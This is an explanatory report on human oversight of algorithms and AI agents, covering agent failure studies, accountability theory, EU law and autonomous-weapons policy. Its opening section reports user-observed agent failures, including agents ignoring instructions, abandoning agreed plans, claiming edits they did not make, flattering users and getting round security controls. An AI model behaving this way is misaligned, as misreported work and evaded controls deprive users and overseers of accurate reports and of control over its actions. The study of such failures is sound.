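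The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They read a sample by hand to list the kinds of failure, used a language model to look for kinds they had missed, and ended with 23. A language model then sorted all the posts and found 4,367 that described at least one failure. The most common kinds were continuing without making progress (15.4 per cent of reported failures), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0), departing from an agreed plan (11.5) and reporting work the agent had not done (10.3). In one case of the last kind, an agent said it had updated 15 files, and the user later found one of them unchanged.

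The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each read short scenarios of five kinds of failure and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 kinds, failures that users rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. Users were most worried about agents getting round security controls, which they rated 4.24 out of 5 for seriousness.

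People rated the more serious failures as harder to notice, which is a problem for anyone relying on a person to catch the worst mistakes. But these ratings are opinions about scenarios, and people who had never met a failure rated it as more serious and harder to notice than people who had. Some of the correlation may therefore come from imagining unfamiliar dangers. A test with planted failures would be needed to show which ones users miss.

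The posts also don't show how common any failure is. The 4,367 posts are 2.7 per cent of the collection, but people post about striking events and seldom about tasks that went well, and one post may cover a hundred tasks or a single one. The sorting program also missed about a third of the failures in a sample that people had checked. Excessive flattery and apology made up only 1.3 per cent of reported failures, yet 13 of the 16 survey participants asked about it had experienced it. Overall, the ranking of failures on Reddit was unrelated to the ranking in the survey.

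Users' memories were also unreliable. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific delegation failure, and none mentioned flattery. The scenarios helped people remember, but the survey counted users who had ever noticed a failure, not failures per task. Only one of 14 had seen an agent expose private information, perhaps because this is rare or because users seldom find out about it. Most participants worked in software or research, and 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure.

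Over the 18 months, the group of failures that includes ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent of those reported in the posts. Agents have probably become better at following instructions, though the share would also have fallen if other complaints had grown faster.

### Laws that rely on a reviewer

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made by machines alone, some require that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm, and some require people's involvement to be "meaningful". Green makes two criticisms of these policies.

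Green sees two flaws in policies that require an official to check an algorithm's output. The first is that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require, for the reasons that studies of automation bias and overrides suggest. The second is that the policies therefore make faulty tools look legitimate without fixing them, because an agency can answer doubts about a tool by pointing to the official who checks it. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green would instead make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could adopt the tool only after public review and democratic approval.

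One reply is that the evidence suggests oversight can work under some conditions. Green cites the Allegheny County call workers, who could check the risk score against other information and followed it less often when it was wrong. Green's demand for evidence would let an agency use oversight where it works.

A second reply is that weak oversight is better than none. That depends on what would happen without the requirement. Imagine an agency that decides 10,000 benefit claims a year. Its officials working alone get 600 wrong, a new tool gets 1,000 wrong, and officials reviewing the tool's decisions catch 200 of those mistakes, leaving 800. If the agency would have used the tool anyway, the reviewers prevent 200 mistakes. If it adopted the tool only because the promise of review reassured everyone, the requirement has led to 200 more mistakes. Green's criticism is strongest in the second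 situation, and it is hard to write a law that distinguishes the two.

Green's alternative also depends on people, and a review board can misjudge a tool, much as Boston's School Committee unanimously approved criteria whose effects families had not seen. But a board can take months to examine thousands of past decisions together, while an official may have a few minutes for one. The board can find errors that don't show in a single case, such as harsher treatment of one group. Boards and officials therefore catch different mistakes, and a government could require both kinds of review.

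### Ways to protect judgement

The simplest remedy is to have people record their own view before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched to the AI's side of an important 25 per cent threshold only 67 times, so they mostly kept to their own judgement. But 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and only 29 corrected a wrong answer. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

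Recording a view first has a drawback when the machine is much more accurate, because people caught in the dominance trap already keep too many of their own wrong answers. It also means doing the task twice. A head nurse could not draw up a whole roster before looking at the planner's, but could write down in a few minutes which nurses need care this week and why.

Another remedy is to give the reviewer information that does not come from the machine. *Trusting the Tool* reports that the machine's own explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task. If the planner justifies a night shift by listing the nurse's certificates and hours of rest, the head nurse sees only the facts the planner used to assign it. A message from the nurse would add new information.

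Mittal and colleagues suggest showing users screenshots or recordings of what an agent did, because the agent's own report may be wrong. They have not tested this, but some users already do something similar. One survey participant had stopped trusting an agent's summaries of its changes to a program and now always read the actual list of changes. The Allegheny workers are the best evidence that independent information helps, but nobody assigned some workers to have it and others to go without, so something else about their work may explain their success.

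Reviewers could also look at fewer cases. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), Green observes that reviewers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule. In four hours, a reviewer can spend one minute on each of 240 cases or six minutes on each of 40.

The strongest evidence for reducing the load comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, which Sánchez describes. In half of the trial, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal. In the other half, software rated the risk, and two radiologists read only the riskiest mammograms while one read the rest. This cut the reading by 44 per cent. The radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and no more cancers came to light between screenings. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images,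 so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the lighter load. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

Having fewer cases to review can make Bainbridge's problem worse, because the reviewer gets less practice and may go for weeks without seeing a mistake. Bainbridge therefore recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The Straits Times notes that airline pilots are also encouraged to fly by hand now and then. The case for such practice rests more on reasoning and aviation's experience than on experiments. The colonoscopy studies do not settle whether it works, since neither compared doctors who kept practising without the software with doctors who did not.

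Practice should help most when people learn how they did, since feedback was part of what doubled the overrides of wrong advice in the Wharton experiment. A head nurse could roster one week a month by hand, compare the result with the planner's, and ask the staff about the differences. Planting errors in the planner's drafts to keep reviewers alert could destroy their trust in the planner, as Bainbridge warned about deliberately raising the rate of computer failures.

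Finally, the person could do part of the work instead of approving all of it. The earlier finding that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task is only exploratory, but it fits Bainbridge's argument, because someone who still does the work keeps the skill and knows what is going on. At Yamanashi, head nurses can already lock some shifts and have the planner fill in the rest. If they did this before the first draft, they would make the decisions that need judgement without having seen the planner's answer.

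The head nurse would still have to know which shifts to lock. Someone who has worked on the ward all week would probably know. If the hospital used the time the planner saves to put each head nurse in charge of three wards, the head nurses would lose much of that knowledge and might only have time to approve the planner's roster.

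## Who answers for the decision, and what does the law require?

Suppose a head nurse in charge of three wards approves the planner's roster, and the nurse spends the night caring for the dying father. When the nurse complains, responsibility could fall on the head nurse who approved the shift, the software firm that built the planner, or the administrator who bought it and then tripled the head nurse's workload.

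"Responsible" has three meanings that matter here. It can mean causing the outcome, which all of these people did to some extent. It can mean being liable to blame or a penalty. It can also mean owing an explanation to the person affected. Someone can be responsible in one of these ways but not the others. A careful driver who hits a child running into the road causes an injury but does not deserve blame. An insurer pays for harm it did not cause. A minister may have to explain to parliament a mistake that a clerk made.

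An automated planner can cause an outcome, but penalizing it makes little sense because somebody else would pay any fine. Developers can retrain it, but that is a repair, not a punishment. Explanation is less straightforward, because a language model can write a fluent account of why it chose a shift, though the account may not match the process that produced the choice. But somebody who owes an explanation also has to answer further questions and perhaps promise to act differently, and others can hold them to that promise. The hospital can use the program's account but has to take responsibility for it.

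### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They have to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by listing what the machine will do. If a candle burns normally and sets a house on fire, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is.
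3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so nobody can write a manual that lists what it will do.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
5. Neither the maker nor the user then has enough control to be responsible. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so it faces a responsibility gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that the lifts do well on average, but could not have predicted this wait.

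The third step needs updating for language models. Developers usually fix a model's internal settings before release, so most models do not keep learning in the way Matthias described. But nobody can list what a model will do with every request, so the argument still holds.

Many critics reply that the gap is an illusion, because people choose to build and use these machines. Someone who lets a large dog off the lead beside a playground cannot predict which child it might bite, but still chose to let it loose. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while Kant used it for the ability to give oneself a moral law. When a company blames a deleted database on an agent's "autonomous" behaviour, it draws attention away from whoever gave the agent permission to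 delete databases.

Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, accepting that a lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. But this makes the maker responsible for taking a risk, and taking a risk is not always wrong. Waymo's cars, for example, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If the company took every reasonable precaution, it may have done nothing wrong by putting the cars on the road, even though some people got hurt.

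Harm without blame is also not new. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss.

The gap is more troubling when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised the case of an autonomous weapon that kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. According to an essay on the Oxford Uehiro blog, officers who knew the weapon would commit war crimes are responsible for using it, so there is no gap. On this view, a gap is most plausible when the officers did not know that it could.

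Others accept that the gap is real and would fill it by assigning liability. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law often separates them. Employers pay for their employees' negligence, and in many countries the owner of a dangerous animal pays for the harm it does, however careful the owner was. Lawyers call liability without fault "strict liability".

Strict liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Suppose a software repair costs €50,000 and would prevent two injuries of €40,000 each. A company that pays for every injury avoids €80,000 in compensation by making the repair. If victims have to prove that the company was at fault, and only one in four can, the expected saving falls to €20,000 and the company does better without the repair. Proof is especially hard when many firms contributed to a system. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*,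 an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the more general point that it is harder to identify who is responsible when technology is complex.

Liability fills only part of the gap, because a family can receive full compensation without learning why the harm happened or hearing anyone admit a mistake. How much this matters depends on an older disagreement about the importance of "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude, which Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* is central to much of the debate. Someone who thinks being responsible largely means being an appropriate target for resentment will think compensation is not enough.

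A third group of replies defends some gaps as desirable. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) starts from choices in which every option wrongs somebody, such as which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. People cope by pretending the choice was not tragic, passing it to someone else, or making it and living with the guilt. Passing it to a machine spares everyone the guilt, but only if they accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

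Danaher's argument is persuasive for a doctor who would otherwise relive the decision for years. But the hospital decides what the machine takes into account, and the family of the patient who was not chosen can reasonably ask why it counted age or ignored dependent children. The argument may justify leaving no one to blame, but the hospital would still owe the family an explanation and would have to stop managers from calling a choice tragic when more beds would have avoided it.

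### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame somebody even when it is unfair. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the passage The Straits Times quotes, Elish writes that the person in a complex automated system may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails.

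A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone.

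The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver was at fault, since watching the road was the whole job. But Uber had assigned one person to watch for hours while little happened, a task that Bainbridge had warned people do badly. Elish's idea applies when the operator's share of the blame is out of proportion to the operator's control, even if the operator was partly at fault.

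To judge the head nurse fairly, the hospital would therefore have to ask how much control the job allowed. With three wards to cover, the head nurse may have had the authority to change the shift but not enough time to check whether it needed changing.

### Meaningful human control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They built on the work of John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose notion of control Matthias had also used.

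The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or operating it who understands what it can do and recognises their responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Someone who clicks "approve" every ten seconds without understanding the system does not have meaningful control. An automatic lift door that reopens when it touches a passenger may be under meaningful control even when nobody is watching it, because its designers understood how it works and it responds to the reason they cared about.

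The hospital's planner fails the tracking condition because nothing in its model lets it respond to the father's presence. It would do better if it sent draft rosters to the nurses and let them refuse shifts. It probably fails the tracing condition too. The firm's engineers understand only the program, the head nurse understands only the ward, and the administrator may understand neither. The hospital could fix this by training one person in both and giving them enough time to do the job.

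Both conditions have weaknesses. Tracking depends on whose reasons count, because a planner could respond perfectly to the management's wish to fill every shift without responding to anything the nurses care about. Tracking is also a matter of degree, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no threshold. Tracing is easy to satisfy on paper, because an organisation can simply name someone as responsible for the system, and that person may then become the crumple zone.

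### Should a person decide even if the machine is more accurate?

When a question has no agreed right answer, accuracy cannot settle who should decide it. Human decisions are harder to justify when right answers exist and a machine reaches them more often than people do. If officials get 60 of 1,000 benefit claims wrong and a program gets 30 wrong, insisting on officials means 30 more people receive a wrong decision. Any argument for doing so has to be one that those people could take seriously.

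One argument, based on dignity, is that whoever sends a person to prison should be able to understand what prison means, which a program cannot do. In 2019 the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that judgement in a democracy should be "role-reversible", meaning that those who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A program does not meet this condition because, unlike a human judge, it cannot be put on trial.

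Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined several such arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and concluded that none justifies the right in general. Human officials also generalise from groups to individuals, and a hurried official may show a claimant less respect than a careful program does. The dignity argument is therefore weak for a credit limit and stronger for prison or killing. Even for killing, it is open to challenge. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths, and the victims' families could question whose dignity the requirement had protected.

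Another argument is that people must be able to contest a decision. Before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison, a Wisconsin judge saw a risk score from a program whose maker kept its method secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the program had calculated it. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld his sentence but ruled that such a score must not determine a sentence.

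Huq replies that human decision-makers are opaque too, since judges may not know their real reasons. Researchers can test a program for errors on thousands of past cases, but they cannot do that with a judge. Huq therefore proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce.

This would help people like Loomis more than it would help the nurse. A planner can be right on average and still lack the one fact that matters in a particular case, and the nurse needs some way to add it. That supports a right to have a person reconsider a decision, though not necessarily a right to have a person make it in the first place. Suppose, using invented figures for the benefit claims, that of the 30 people who get a wrong decision from the program, 20 appeal and officials correct 15 of those decisions. Whether appeals reduce the total number of errors then depends on how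 many correct decisions the officials overturn by mistake.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Officials decide | 60 |
| Program decides, no appeal | 30 |
| Program decides, officials overturn 5 right decisions on appeal | 20 |
| Program decides, officials overturn 20 right decisions on appeal | 35 |

Officials who are less accurate than the program overall can still improve on its decisions here, because people who appeal often bring information the program never had. This arrangement does not help the ten wronged people who did not appeal, and they may be the ones with the least time or confidence. The agency should therefore also check some decisions that nobody has challenged.

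The argument from mercy concerns people whom the rules permit someone to punish or kill. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The soldier was a lawful target, but Orwell did not fire, because a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow creature". A programmer could add an exception for half-dressed soldiers, but nobody would have thought of it beforehand, and the next such case would be different.

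However, people show mercy unevenly. In the New York bail data, judges' departures from their usual practice were mostly noise. A defendant may do better because they remind the judge of a relative. One compromise is to let a person make a machine's decision more lenient but never harsher. This works for a fine, where leniency does little harm, but less well for bail, where other people bear the risk if the judge is wrong.

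Together, these arguments support having a person decide when the state imprisons or kills someone, and having a person review lesser decisions when someone disputes them. They do not support having a person review every automated decision.

### Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation

European law comes closest to a general right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their point of view, and contest the decision.

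An organisation might try to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities therefore require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

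In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a decision split between two organisations. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled the other way, the applicant could not have got an explanation from either organisation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan. The ruling closed this small responsibility gap by making the scoring agency answerable too.

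In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used their data. A copy of the formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court. The regulator or court then decides how much the customer may see, a procedure that did not exist in Loomis.

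Under the GDPR, liability falls on the controller, the organisation that decides how to use the data, not on the employee who reviews the case. A person who suffers damage can claim compensation, and regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 22 might not help the nurse, because one night shift probably doesn't have a significant enough effect. But a court could well treat a decision as solely automated if the software cut the nurse's pay or led to dismissal, and the head nurse had approved its last two hundred recommendations unchanged. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that companies could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

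The United States has no general federal equivalent, though some agencies have adopted their own limits. The Department of Homeland Security prohibits relying solely on AI for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. However, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a revised policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive even its prohibitions where other law allows.

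### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 gives rights to the person affected, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the machine and the person watching it. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit, education and policing. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

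- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely by face or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation of the part the system played.

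This describes judgement more fully than most laws do, and it assigns duties to those who can meet them. A maker that offers no way to reverse an output breaks the law, regardless of who was on duty. But knowing about automation bias does not always prevent it, and physicians with AI training have still followed a model's errors. Green would require evidence that each overseer catches mistakes, but the Act does not.

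The duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit, is 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, are postponed to 2028.

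The maker is liable for the design, and the organisation using the system is liable for choosing and supporting the overseer. Either can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act itself gives victims no right to compensation. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for them to prove fault but, as Medsker and Virmani note, the EU has withdrawn it.

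The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers some of the same issues. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, including software. Makers are strictly liable for defects that cause injury or damage to property. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, so a maker cannot avoid liability simply by pointing out that the machine changed its own behaviour, as in Matthias's lift example. If the technology is too complex for a victim to prove a defect, the court can presume there was one if that is likely. The directive covers psychological harm only if doctors would recognise it as a medical condition, so the nurse's distress would probably not qualify.

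The nurse's roster may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules as well. The rules cover software that allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, but the planner uses certificates, rest hours and nights worked. A court might have to decide whether a certificate counts as a personal trait.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This does not mean that a human must be in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon, and then let the weapon pick the individual targets.

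According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive does require a weapon's controls to be "readily understandable to trained operators", so that they can make informed decisions. It also requires the department to test the weapon under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The Arms Control Association criticises the directive for never defining "appropriate levels". American officials have defended the flexibility, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. Their argument is reasonable, since a system that shoots down incoming missiles leaves no time for approval, but without a definition it is hard for anyone outside the department to show that a weapon breaks the rule.

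The directive makes those who authorise or operate a weapon responsible for doing so with care and within the law of war, and a soldier who breaks that law can face a military trial. The directive gives victims no right to sue, and American law bars claims against the government that arise from combat. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, American law has also protected contractors from many claims over designs that the government approved. A soldier who did everything the directive required, but whose weapon then killed people who were surrendering, would probably have committed no crime. The responsibility gap is most plausible in a case much like this one.

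The 2023 wording may not last. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. Military AI projects also do not always follow existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which four of ten officials developing military AI said that their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.

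Because American law does not require a person to approve each attack, some companies have tried to require it by contract. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

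### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the existing law of war applies to them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

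A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, doubts that autonomous weapons can read "contextual signals" as a person would. Surrender is hard to specify in advance because a frightened soldier may drop a rifle, wave a shirt or just stop running. Haines's doubt concerns current technology, so better machines could resolve it, but they would not remove the objection that killing by machine violates human dignity. Secretary-General António Guterres appears to rely on that objection when he calls autonomous killing "a moral red line".

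The talks take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. An expert group finished three years of work on 4 September 2026 by adopting its report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. Its members had argued over how to describe the human role. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which follows the talks for peace campaigners, records that one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The second phrase leaves a government more room to decide what a situation requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross kept to the first phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement during the final conference in which it urged states to act now.

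The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Any of the 128 parties can block a decision.

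The outcome therefore sets no new standard for what a person must be able to do before a weapon fires, and it leaves liability unchanged. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and can owe compensation to another state. Individuals can be tried for war crimes, but most of these require intent. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but that rule depends on the subordinates being people, because a weapon cannot commit a crime.

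Countries that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the convention, as others did in the 1990s to ban landmines. The United States never joined that ban, but according to WGCU it has gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles.
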